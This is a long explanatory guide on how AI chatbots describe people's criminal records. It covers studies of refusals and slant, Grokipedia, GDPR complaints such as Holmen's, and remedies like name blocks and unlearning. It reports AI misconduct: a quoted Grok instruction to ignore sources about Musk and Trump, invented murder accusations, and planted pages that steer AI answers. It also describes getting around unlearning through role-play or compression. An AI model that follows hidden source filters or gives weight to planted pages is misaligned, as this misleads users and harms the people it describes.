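Owen is running for city council and has two convictions for drunk driving, from 1997 and 2009. On his campaign website, he describes both and says he has not had a drink since the second. When a voter asks the chatbot about him, the model should mention both convictions in one sentence, because he is seeking public office, repeated the offence, and has chosen to talk about it. Either offence alone might be too old and too minor to mention. The model should attribute the claim about his drinking to him and check the website against a court record or news report, since candidates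 have a reason to present their past favourably.

If Owen loses, leaves politics and takes the page down, the model should not stop mentioning his convictions right away, because people may still be discussing the election. After ten years out of public life, it should treat him much as it treats Ruth.

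## Step 5: give damaging facts their proper weight

After deciding to include a conviction in its answer, a model has to choose how much to say about it, where to put it and which words to use, and it can get all of these wrong even if every sentence is true.

### One record, three descriptions

Suppose a homeowner asks about X, the contractor, and the model has found and checked these facts:

- X has restored old houses for thirty years.
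- In 2014 prosecutors charged X with defrauding customers and falsifying safety records.
- A jury acquitted X of fraud and convicted X of falsifying the records of three houses. The judge fined X $20,000.
- In 2019 the city gave X an award for restoring a theatre.
- News reports mention no later charges.

A hostile writer could turn them into this:

> X is a convicted criminal. In 2014 prosecutors charged X with defrauding homeowners and falsifying safety records, and a jury found X guilty of falsifying the records of three family homes. The judge fined X $20,000. Despite the conviction, X still works on people's houses.

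A flattering writer could produce this:

> X is an award-winning restorer with thirty years' experience of historic houses. In 2019 the city honoured X for restoring its old theatre. X also came through a difficult trial in 2014, when a jury cleared X of fraud.

A proportionate answer would look more like this:

> X is a building contractor who has restored old houses for thirty years. In 2014 a jury convicted X of falsifying the safety records of three houses and acquitted X of defrauding customers. The judge fined X $20,000. X won a city award in 2019 for restoring a theatre. I found no reports of later charges.

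The hostile and flattering versions mislead mainly by leaving out facts. The hostile one omits the acquittal, so readers may assume that X got away with fraud or is still suspected of it. The flattering one omits the conviction and implies that X won the case. That implication is worse than not mentioning the trial, because a homeowner who later hears about the trial will think they already know how it ended.

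The order of facts matters because many people read only the first sentence or two. If a description opens with "X is a convicted criminal", even the fact that X still has a job sounds sinister. The proportionate version starts with X's trade, which the homeowner asked about. It then puts the conviction before the award, because the conviction matters more to someone deciding whether to hire X.

The amount of space given to the case also affects how serious it seems. Every sentence of the hostile version is about the case or refers to it, as if X had done nothing else in thirty years. A passing mention at the end of a long answer would make the conviction look like a technicality. In the proportionate version, two of the five sentences cover the verdict and penalty.

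Much of the remaining unfairness comes from individual words and short phrases. "Convicted criminal" is accurate, but it also fits a murderer, so naming the offence is fairer and more informative. "Despite the conviction" implies that X should have stopped working, which no court ordered. Wikipedia has a list of words it warns editors about, including "award-winning", "renowned" and "visionary". *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), a test of AI-written encyclopedia articles, quotes the list and Wikipedia's advice to use facts and attribution instead. If the model names the award and who gave it, the homeowner can judge how impressive it is. From "controversial" or "disgraced", readers learn that somebody objects to X, but not who or why.

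The acquittal is worth including because a homeowner who learns of the conviction will probably look up the trial, and the first report they find may be about the fraud charge. Half a sentence is enough to prepare them. Including it was still the hardest choice, since denying an accusation the homeowner has never heard can make them more suspicious.

### How much space a conviction deserves

The space a damaging fact gets should depend on how large a part it plays in what the person is known for, so good and bad facts need not get equal space. If someone is known only for a crime, nearly the whole answer may have to be about it, while a clause would be enough for a prime minister's minor conviction from student days.

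The model should mainly consider how much the conviction bears on what the user wants to know. It can also look at how much space reliable writers give the conviction when they describe the person's whole life. It shouldn't simply count articles, because newspapers cover trials but not routine good work. Nine out of ten articles about X could concern the trial even if X did good work for thirty years.

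The model can also imagine cutting the answer to one sentence. "X restores old houses and has a 2014 conviction for falsifying safety records" still contains what the homeowner most needs. When a user asks for a longer answer, the model should not fill the extra space with details of the case just because court reports have the most detail.

### What models leave out

Noels and colleagues counted refusals and omissions in 14 models' answers about political figures and sorted the refusals by probable cause. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, for example, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic. Error messages and canned replies, which repeat the same wording across many answers, suggest a separate filter around the model. Refusals that the model generates itself more likely come from its training. In the researchers' tests, Google's Gemini refused far more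 often with the default safety filters that ordinary users get than with its adjustable filters turned off.

Another model decided which answers counted as refusals, and some of its decisions were odd. Gemini once replied that there were two prominent people called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The judging model counted this as a refusal, although a careful model should tell namesakes apart.

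#### Agreement as the yardstick

To find omissions, the researchers had a Gemini model judge whether each description presented the person as having committed, or fought against, any of 14 internationally banned crimes, such as genocide, corruption and drug trafficking. The model did the same for human rights and the UN's development goals, so the study also counted missing praise.

Nobody has an authoritative list of what each description ought to contain, so the researchers expected it to mention a crime only if at least 80% of the models did. If all 14 models gave usable descriptions, at least 12 had to mention the crime, because 11 out of 14 is only 79%. The method can therefore catch at most two models leaving out the same crime. If three or more leave it out, none of them is counted. The study is good at finding a model that differs from the others, but it can't find whitewashing that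 most developers have in common.

The majority can also be wrong. If 12 models falsely described someone as guilty of corruption, the two that correctly did not would be recorded as omitting a crime. Nobody compared the reading model's interpretation of each description with a court record.

The list of crimes also leaves out murder, assault and ordinary fraud, so it is a poor match for most accused people. X's conviction for falsifying safety records would not have counted. Many of the political figures are dead. Their names came from an earlier study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), which included people born after 1850 who were still alive or had died after 1920. Under English and American law, nobody can defame the dead, so developers have less reason to make their models cautious about them, and omission rates for living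 people alone could be higher.

#### Figures from the developer's own country

Some models refused most often when asked about people from their developer's country. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about people born in China than about people from elsewhere, and DeepSeek declined to discuss Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia. Gemini, with its default filters, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many of the other models showed no such pattern. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often omitted information from its answers.

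There is less evidence on omissions than on refusals. The models agreed on at least one crime-related fact for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, compared with 102 of the 408 born elsewhere in Asia. With nine people, a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points.

The researchers say they use the word "censorship" without assuming intent, and some of what they call "soft censorship" may be brevity. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to omit the most, and they also gave the shortest answers, averaging between about 1,000 and 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text), while DeepSeek averaged about 2,900. But a short answer that omits a conviction still misleads the user. The study did not measure whether models drop crimes before or after less important facts, which would be useful to know.

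### How models slant a description

A model can mention every crime and still make the person sound admirable. To measure this kind of slant, Buyl and colleagues first asked 19 models to describe 3,991 people, without hinting that they were interested in opinions. Then, in a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Asking for a description is closer to ordinary use than giving the model a political questionnaire.

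Ratings depended on where the developer was based and on the language of the question. The researchers compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated much more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

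Models from the same country also differed. Google's model was more favourable than xAI's to people associated with progressive causes and less favourable to people associated with national sovereignty.

One of the study's 61 labels marked people involved in corruption. Models from Arab countries were relatively favourable to these people, and models from Russian organisations were relatively critical. But asking in Russian made models relatively favourable to them, so the developer's location and the user's language can have opposite effects.

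The main weakness of this design is that each model graded its own work. If a Chinese and an American model give different ratings, they may have written different descriptions or applied different standards for what counts as positive. Graders vary a great deal. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four newer models rate the same encyclopedia articles. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of them neutral and Claude only 25%.

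Buyl and colleagues decline to call any of the models biased, because they think neutrality is itself a political idea. This is reasonable when models disagree about free markets, but less helpful when they describe a conviction, because there is a court record to check the description against. Models that disagree about whether someone was a good president can still report the same verdict.

Both studies used models from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated either on newer ones. The closest recent work uses questionnaires. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, a 62-statement political test. Switching the test from English to Spanish or French reversed four or five of the ten pairwise rankings between models, though some of those models were close together to begin with.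 The paper also cites a study of five Western European languages that found hardly any differences, so the effect depends on the test.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on the language of the question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites an older finding that Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English. According to research cited in *We're Cooked!* (2026), much geopolitical bias comes from post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, and the language of the question amplifies it. If so, developers can't attribute all of this bias to the text they collected from the internet.

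### Gender and race

Researchers have used both invented and real people to study differences between groups. They can change an invented person's gender or race and keep everything else the same.

*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) asked three models for biographies of invented people with various occupations. It then used software to sort the sentences into "agentic" ones, where the person leads or decides, and "communal" ones, where the person helps or cares for others. The gap between men and women was larger in the models' biographies than in human-written ones, and the models consistently described groups such as Black women as less active.

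Telling the models to avoid bias had mixed results. On the study's scale, where zero means that a model treats all groups the same, ChatGPT's score for biographies fell from 50.7 to 29.9, but Llama 3's rose from 37.1 to 58.9. These models are old and mostly small, but a developer should still check that such an instruction works before relying on it.

A model that tends to describe women as less active might also understate their responsibility for crimes more often than men's, though Wan and Chang did not test this. For example, it might write "she became involved in a records scandal," which makes the crime sound like bad luck, instead of "she falsified the records."

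The evidence on real people concerns different problems. *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (Fan and Gardent, 2022) collected web pages about 1,527 women who already had Wikipedia biographies. On average, the pages overlapped with 24.9% of a woman's biography, compared with 39.8% for a general sample of biographies. Gender may not explain the whole gap, because Fan and Gardent deliberately included many scientists and women from Asia and Africa. But if the web has less about a woman's career, one widely reported accusation can easily take up too much of her biography.

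In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had models summarise life-story interviews with 154 Black and white Americans, and found racial and gender bias. One man had described early success at school and the family problems that preceded his addiction. A summary left out the early part and stated that his entire life had revolved around addiction. A Black interviewee had described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, which another summary misrepresented as "hatred for white people".

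The first of these errors gives facts the wrong weight, and the second is a false accusation. A model could make the first error in describing a criminal case if it reported the offence but left out everything the judge said about how it came about.

None of these three studies measured how models describe crimes, so they can't show whether a model uses harsher words for the same offence when the offender is Black, or gentler ones when the offender is a woman. This gap is serious because the crime reporting in models' training text may have the same faults.

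### An instruction to protect two people

Slant can also be deliberate. In February 2025, X users noticed that the instructions for Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed a former OpenAI employee at xAI who had not asked for approval. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He also called it "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025).

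The instruction removed sources before Grok wrote anything. Grok could then summarise and cite the remaining pages accurately, and a user who checked every citation would find nothing wrong. A company could hide a politician's conviction in the same way. People found this instruction because xAI let them read it. A filter built into a model's training or search index would be much harder to spot.

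*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok that July to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. This instruction is more defensible, since newspapers do have political leanings. But for most trials, news reports are the only account that a model can easily find, so a model given this instruction has to distinguish the verdicts in those reports from the viewpoints.

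### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk promoted the encyclopedia as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, and several studies have compared the two.

Vlahos and colleagues compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about 1,394 people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023, most of whom are presumably still alive. All four of the models used as judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. They rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7%, and the bias was more often in the politician's favour. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia particularly favoured social liberals.

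If these ratings are right, whitewashing may be a bigger problem than defamation in both encyclopedias. But an article can be too flattering without omitting a crime, and the judges did not check for such omissions.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence *s*, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography *y* with *n* sentences has the lean

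$$\text{lean}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in y}\left[\,p_{\text{conservative}}(s) - p_{\text{liberal}}(s)\,\right]$$

so a positive number means that the text reads as if a conservative wrote it. For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers also had a score *v* based on their votes, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. The difference between the two encyclopedias was roughly

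$$\text{lean}_{\text{Grokipedia}} - \text{lean}_{\text{Wikipedia}} = 0.067 + 0.227\,v$$

A conservative with a score of 0.5 therefore reads about 0.18 further right on Grokipedia, while a liberal with a score of −0.5 reads about 0.05 further left. The shift changes direction at a score of about −0.3. Many of the politicians are historical, going back to Andrew Jackson, but the pattern was almost the same for the 488 current members of Congress.

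Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This would be a bad way to describe a conviction, since supporters are the most likely to dismiss it. But the classifier can't always distinguish taking a politician's side from describing their views, so some of the difference may be harmless.

A comparison of two groups of Republicans showed no sign that Grokipedia favours Musk's political allies. Those in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for those in similar races without its money. The groups had only 27 and 31 people, so the difference could easily be chance.

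Other work suggests that Grokipedia treats some politicians more harshly than Wikipedia does. *What did Elon change?* (2025) looked closely at the entries for two living politicians, one British and one American, and found that Grokipedia gave more prominence to alleged controversies. The researchers call this part of their evidence anecdotal. They also found that Grokipedia tended to rely on weaker sources in entries on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament.

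*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) counted how many sentences in each article's introduction contained praise and how many focused on disputes. The counts were similar in both encyclopedias for more than three-quarters of the subjects, with notable exceptions in American politics.

Wikipedia also seems to put more effort into sourcing biographies than Grokipedia does. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that political biographies lead Wikipedia's 50 most-cited articles, while almost all of Grokipedia's are about geography. The study suggests Wikipedia's policy on living people as one possible reason, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the biographies it names are of Lenin, Stalin, Mandela and Gaddafi, who are all dead.

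Slant in Grokipedia can reach people who never visit it, because AI systems cite it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, quote a March 2026 count of about 356,000 such citations, most often by ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. They found no article that had changed between April 24 and early August. If a politician was acquitted in May, their Grokipedia biography would still have described the trial as pending that summer. A model should therefore treat Grokipedia as it would another chatbot's answer and look for the underlying sources.

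### Pages written for AI to find

Wealthy people have long paid to push bad news down their search results. BuzzFeed News described a network of ten websites and several fake Twitter accounts apparently used to spread praise of a billionaire after his arrest in France. His foundation denied any role. The pages could work without persuading anyone, as long as they appeared above the news reports.

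Reputation firms now sell similar services for AI answers. NetReputation's *Online Reputation Blog* promotes "generative engine optimization", or trying to influence what AI systems write, and covers how to correct AI-generated claims about a person. This can be honest, as when someone wants a chatbot to stop making a false accusation. Everything-PR's *Can You Pay to Remove Negative Info From ChatGPT?* (2026) reviewed eight brands and found guarantees for removing web pages but none for changing AI answers.

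Influencing an AI answer can still be very easy. SEC Newgate, a communications consultancy, describes an experiment by Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist. He spent twenty minutes writing an article for his own website with made-up rankings and a made-up competition. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims as fact.

Changing what a chatbot says about a subject is much harder when the press has already covered it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation in which a consultant's client wanted ChatGPT to stop saying it was from China. Major news outlets had already reported the company's origins, and the consultant admitted, "We can't fight against that."

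These examples involve a company and a journalist's test, and there is little public reporting on how often accused people try the same thing. But they suggest that planted pages will work best for people like X, whose conviction may appear in only one local newspaper report.

A model can avoid giving repeated claims too much weight by counting independent sources instead of pages. Suppose a search for X returns eleven glowing profiles and one newspaper report of the verdict. If the model weighs pages equally, the conviction gets about 8% of the weight. But if all eleven profiles repeat the same press release from X, there are only two sources, X and the newspaper, and the newspaper is the better source on what the jury decided. The same rule protects X if a rival contractor puts up eleven pages calling X a fraud.

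## Step 6: correct or remove a false description

Some false descriptions will get past all these checks. The person described then needs somewhere to complain, and the company has to find the source of the error before it can stop its model from repeating it.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with three sons and no public role, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and had tried to kill the third. It also made up that the two boys' bodies lay in a pond near their home in Trondheim, that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison, and that the case had shocked the nation. The privacy group noyb (2025) quotes the answer in the complaint it filed for him.

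Some of the details were true. Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was about right. These details made the story more frightening, because a neighbour who recognised them might believe the rest.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. On March 20, 2025, noyb took his case to Norway's data protection authority under the EU's GDPR, which Norway also applies. Noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output, train the model further until it gave accurate results about him, restrict its use of his data during the investigation, and notify everyone who had received the output. It also suggested a fine.

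OpenAI said the false story came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) accepts that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for information about people. noyb still objects that the false data may remain inside the model, where Holmen can't check.

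In April 2024, noyb filed an earlier complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong, as Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reported. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts.

Holmen would have had a weak defamation case, since there is no sign that anyone else received the false answer before he publicised it. The GDPR doesn't require that anyone else received it, so it suits people who catch an error early. But the GDPR complaint has moved very slowly. noyb wanted Norway to decide the case, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office was mostly a sales operation with no real power over the model, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator. In late November 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending, with no log entries since June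 2025.

The birthday complaint followed a similar route. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian regulator attempted conciliation in May 2024 and that the complaint reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025. It was still pending in late 2025.

Long gaps are not unusual in data protection cases. Rijo (2026), in *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine*, found no recorded step on 1,702 of the days that Norway's regulator spent on an unrelated case. Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that contacts to Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, rose 45% in 2025, largely because people now draft complaints with language models. Accuracy may not be the Commission's first concern. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) has chapters on transparency, legal basis, children and the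 right to object, but none on accuracy or erasure.

### What the GDPR requires

A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data, so a company can't avoid the GDPR by pointing out that the crime never happened. Three duties matter most here:

- **Accuracy.** A company must keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct what is wrong without delay.
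- **Rectification.** A person can have false data corrected and incomplete data completed.
- **Erasure.** A person can have data deleted in some circumstances, for example if the company had no lawful basis for using it. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and information.

The company normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complicated. The person can ask the company to restrict its use of the data while it checks a disputed fact.

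X, the contractor, could use rectification to correct a false claim about prison. X could also ask for the acquittal to be added if an answer mentioned only the fraud charge. Getting the real conviction erased from answers would be much harder while X still works on people's houses.

Holmen's case doesn't fit these duties as clearly. His complaint asked for accurate results about him, but a model would need more information about a private person to provide them. "I don't know of anyone by that name" is a better answer, and it amounts to erasure.

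How much work counts as "every reasonable step" depends partly on whether the duty covers the model or only its answers.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

Hamburg's privacy regulator concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models do not store personal data. A language model breaks text into pieces called tokens and stores numbers that represent how the tokens relate to each other. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these tokens identifies anyone. The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a pattern in German rather than information about Mia Müller.

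The regulator knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but said that this usually takes expertise, money and access to the training text, and that European judges disregard a way of identifying someone if it takes disproportionate effort. It also warned that a model can produce true details by coincidence.

On this view, someone a chatbot describes falsely can demand to have the chatbot's inputs and outputs disclosed to them, corrected or erased, but can't demand the same for the model. A filter that reliably blocked the false answer would presumably be enough.

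The EDPB (2024), the board of European privacy regulators, took a different view five months later in its Opinion 28/2024. It wrote that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if those numbers look nothing like the original text. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant for everyone in the training data. This applies to direct extraction and to answers to ordinary questions, even when the disclosure is accidental. A model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training can't be anonymous.

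The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wanted regulators to decide case by case. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counts 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the board's opinion on AI models and predicts that regulators will reach different conclusions.

The board has the better argument about famous people. If a model reliably gives a senator's birthday without searching, it makes little difference to the senator that the date is spread over millions of numbers. Hamburg's point about coincidence is stronger in Holmen's case. Suppose 50,000 people ask about themselves and get invented biographies, and one in 500 of those biographies matches the person's real home town and children by chance. About 100 people will get a match, and they are the most likely to complain. The true details about Holmen may have come from the training data, but their accuracy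 doesn't prove that they did.

Both sides agree that the GDPR covers what a chatbot tells its users, but they disagree about whether hiding a false claim is enough. noyb argues that the law applies equally to data inside a company's systems and data it shares. That argument helps Holmen only if the model contains the false claim.

#### Later developments

German regulators have not all followed Hamburg. The federal regulator, BfDI (2025), wrote that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that an image generator did not store copies of the pictures used to train it. Neither judgment interprets the GDPR, but the Munich court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's.

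The EU may also change the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states rejected this change in October 2026. But they supported a new article that would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest" instead of consent. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that the promised safeguards add nothing to existing law.

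None of this is in force. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations come after that. The new article would make it harder for someone like Holmen to argue that OpenAI had no right to use his data. But a company with a lawful basis for using personal data must also keep it accurate, so his main argument should still hold.

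### One complaint, from receipt to cause

Suppose X learns from a customer that a chatbot has falsely described X as having gone to prison for defrauding elderly homeowners. A useful complaint can be very short:

> On December 1, 2026, your chatbot told a customer that I went to prison for fraud. She had asked, "Is X a reliable builder?" I have attached her screenshot. I have never been to prison, and a jury acquitted me of fraud in 2014. I am 47 and restore old houses in this county.

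This complaint gives the company the false words, the question, the date and enough detail to distinguish X from anyone with the same name. Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that Irish regulators also want complaints to be "short and to the point". The company shouldn't demand a passport scan unless it has a real doubt about who is complaining.

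How much proof X should have to supply depends on whether the accusation has a source. If the company looks for a source and finds none, it should remove the accusation without asking X for further proof, since someone in Holmen's position could hardly provide documents showing that a murder never happened. If a newspaper reported that X went to prison, X should supply something that contradicts the report, such as the judgment or a published correction. This is close to the European rule for delisting.

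The company should hide the claim about prison while it investigates. It can do this within hours because it doesn't first need to know why the model made the mistake.

#### Reproducing the output

Next, the company should try to get the same answer, starting with the customer's exact question and the version of the model that she used. One clean answer proves very little. If a false claim appears in a share *r* of answers, the chance that *n* separate attempts all miss it is

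$$(1-r)^n$$

If the claim appears in one answer out of 20, there is about a 60% chance that it won't appear in ten attempts. The company should therefore ask many times, each in a new conversation, and treat the screenshot as evidence even if it can't reproduce the answer. If the customer agrees, it can also look up the original conversation in its own records.

#### Finding the cause

The company can then change one thing at a time, such as whether web search is on. Suppose the false claim appears in 12 of 40 answers with search off and in one of 40 with it on. The error then comes mainly from training, and search usually keeps it out of the answers. If the claim appears only with search on, the company should read the pages the model fetched. One of them may contain the error, or the model may have misread a page about someone else.

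If the claim appears only when the question assumes that X went to prison, the question's wording is part of the cause. The company should also check whether the customer's chatbot had saved something from her earlier conversations, such as a neighbour's rumour about X. A test on a new account without those memories would not produce the claim, and the company might wrongly conclude that it had nothing to fix.

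### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What a homeowner asking about X would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the name | An error or a refusal | Hides X's real conviction, and everyone else called X |
| Correct or exclude a web page | An answer based on the other pages | Does nothing about errors from training |
| Add a correction for the model to read | The right verdict, if the model follows the correction | May affect a namesake |
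| Retrain without the false page | An answer from a model that never saw it | Far too expensive for one complaint |
| Unlearning | Probably a vaguer answer | The knowledge can return, and nearby facts can suffer |

#### Blocking a name

In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it tried to write "David Mayer". OpenAI soon restored the name, saying one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. Other names stayed blocked for longer, including Jonathan Turley, the law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a harassment claim, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor.

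A block can suppress true information along with a false claim, as it did in Hood's case. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for his part in a bribery scandal, when he had reported the bribery. The block stopped that claim, but it also stopped ChatGPT from telling anyone that he was the whistleblower.

Blocking X's name also hides everyone else who has it. If 50 other people share the name, correcting one answer about X this way hides all of them. One David Mayer, a theatre historian who died in 2023, had already had years of trouble because a Chechen militant had used his name as an alias. People could also exploit a block by hiding the blocked name in a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

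The blocks also applied to ChatGPT but not to OpenAI's API, so the model had evidently not changed. A block is defensible as an emergency measure for a few days, but it is a poor permanent remedy. A filter that looks for X's name together with mentions of prison would do less damage, though it would still have to allow "X did not go to prison".

#### Correcting sources and adding instructions

If the false claim comes from a web page, the company can stop using that page in answers about X, and X can ask the page's owner to correct it. But the page may be accurate and about someone else. The articles behind the false description of the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac were about another man with the same surname, so excluding them altogether would have hidden real convictions. Google needed to keep the articles and stop connecting them with MacIsaac.

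For an error from training, the company can keep a short correction and show it to the model whenever a question appears to be about X:

> X, a building contractor aged 47, has never been to prison. In 2014 a jury acquitted X of fraud but convicted X of falsifying safety records. A model should use this description only if the question concerns X's legal history or suitability for work.

Without the last sentence, the model might tell someone who only asked for X's telephone number that the prison story is false. The age and trade help to stop the model from applying the correction to other people with the same name. This correction is probably the best remedy for X, together with a rule that the model must search before it describes anyone's criminal record. The correction takes little effort to add, a person can read it, and the company can withdraw it if it proves wrong. However, it doesn't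 reach copies of an open model that other people run on their own computers.

#### Retraining and unlearning

A company could delete a false article from its training text and train the model again. Retraining a leading model for each complaint would cost far too much, but developers train new models regularly and can leave the article out of the next one. Deleting articles wouldn't have helped Holmen if, as seems likely, no article ever accused him of murder.

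Machine unlearning tries to get a similar result without starting again. Ordinary training changes a model's numbers, written θ, to reduce its error in predicting text. A simple form of unlearning increases the error on text about the target while keeping it low on everything else, by minimising

$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Here *L* is the prediction error on each set of text, and λ controls how strongly the model forgets. The knowledge remains if λ is too low, but if λ is too high, the model also loses facts about the person's colleagues, home town or profession.

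The benchmark *RWKU* (Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning on 200 famous people. It used 13,131 questions to check whether models had forgotten these people and 11,379 to check whether they had kept related knowledge. More than half of the first group tried to get around the unlearning, for example with synonyms, role-play or another language. Models that seemed to have forgotten a person when asked directly often still produced the facts in response to these questions or when asked to fill in a blank. Stronger forgetting also tended to damage the related knowledge, and forgetting many people at once was much harder than forgetting one.

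Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) edited single facts out of a small open model, then tried to recover them by rephrasing the question or inspecting the model's internal calculations. They succeeded up to 38% of the time, counting an attempt as successful if the answer appeared in a short list of guesses.

Deleted knowledge can also return without clever questions from an attacker. Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, but had 83% of it after the researchers compressed them, which companies often do to save money. That test used news articles and books, not facts about people.

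These methods are a few years old, and newer ones may well work better. The more basic problem is that unlearning removes what a model has learned, and ChatGPT probably never learned a claim that Holmen had committed murder. It had too little information about him and filled the gap with an invented story. Removing his home town from the model as well would make his biography less recognisable, but could leave the model just as likely to invent a crime. Training it to respond that it has too little information about him is a better fix. Unlearning makes more sense when a model has learned something it shouldn't repeat, such as a false newspaper story or the name of someone with a spent conviction.

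### Requests from powerful people

An easy removal process would attract people who want to hide the truth. A minister with a bribery conviction can pay lawyers to send a hundred complaints, while the victims will probably never learn that the chatbot has stopped mentioning the conviction. A company under pressure will be tempted to remove the description, since deleting a true statement carries little legal risk.

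The company should therefore aim to correct false claims rather than to protect the people they describe. If the minister shows that the chatbot misstated the sentence the court imposed, the company should correct that detail and keep the conviction. A second employee should review any request to remove a true fact about someone with a public role, and the company should publish how many such requests it receives and grants. It could also name the public figures who made them, but not private people who ask for corrections, because a list of people who complained about false accusations would spread those accusations.

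When a complaint includes a court order, the reviewer should also look it up in the court's own records instead of relying on the copy. Eugene Volokh has found dozens of forged court orders among removal requests sent to Google.

These precautions would slow the review of honest complaints from politicians, who also suffer from invented accusations. The delay is tolerable if the company immediately hides any accusation that has no source and saves the longer review for facts that have one.

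### Testing the fix and telling X

After making the correction, the company should repeat the customer's question and then vary it, because "Who is X?", "Has X been to prison?" and "Why did X go to prison?" could produce three different answers. The company should also try a misspelled name and the other languages that X's customers speak. By the formula above, 59 answers in a row without the false claim would show, with 95% confidence, that it appears in fewer than one answer in 20. For an accusation of murder, the company should aim for a much lower rate, which takes more attempts.

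The developer also has to check that the model still reports X's conviction for falsifying safety records, because the correction may have removed true information along with the false claim. It has to check too that the model still describes the other people called X correctly. It should run the same questions again whenever it updates the model or its search system, because a fix for one version may not work in the next.

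Holmen's template reply is a good example of what not to send. X's could read:

> You were right. Our chatbot made the false claim about prison in 12 of 40 tests without web search. We have added a correction, and the claim did not appear in 300 further tests. We can't guarantee that it will never return. Answers about your work may still mention your 2014 conviction for falsifying safety records, because the court record supports it. If you disagree, you can ask for another review or complain to your data protection regulator.

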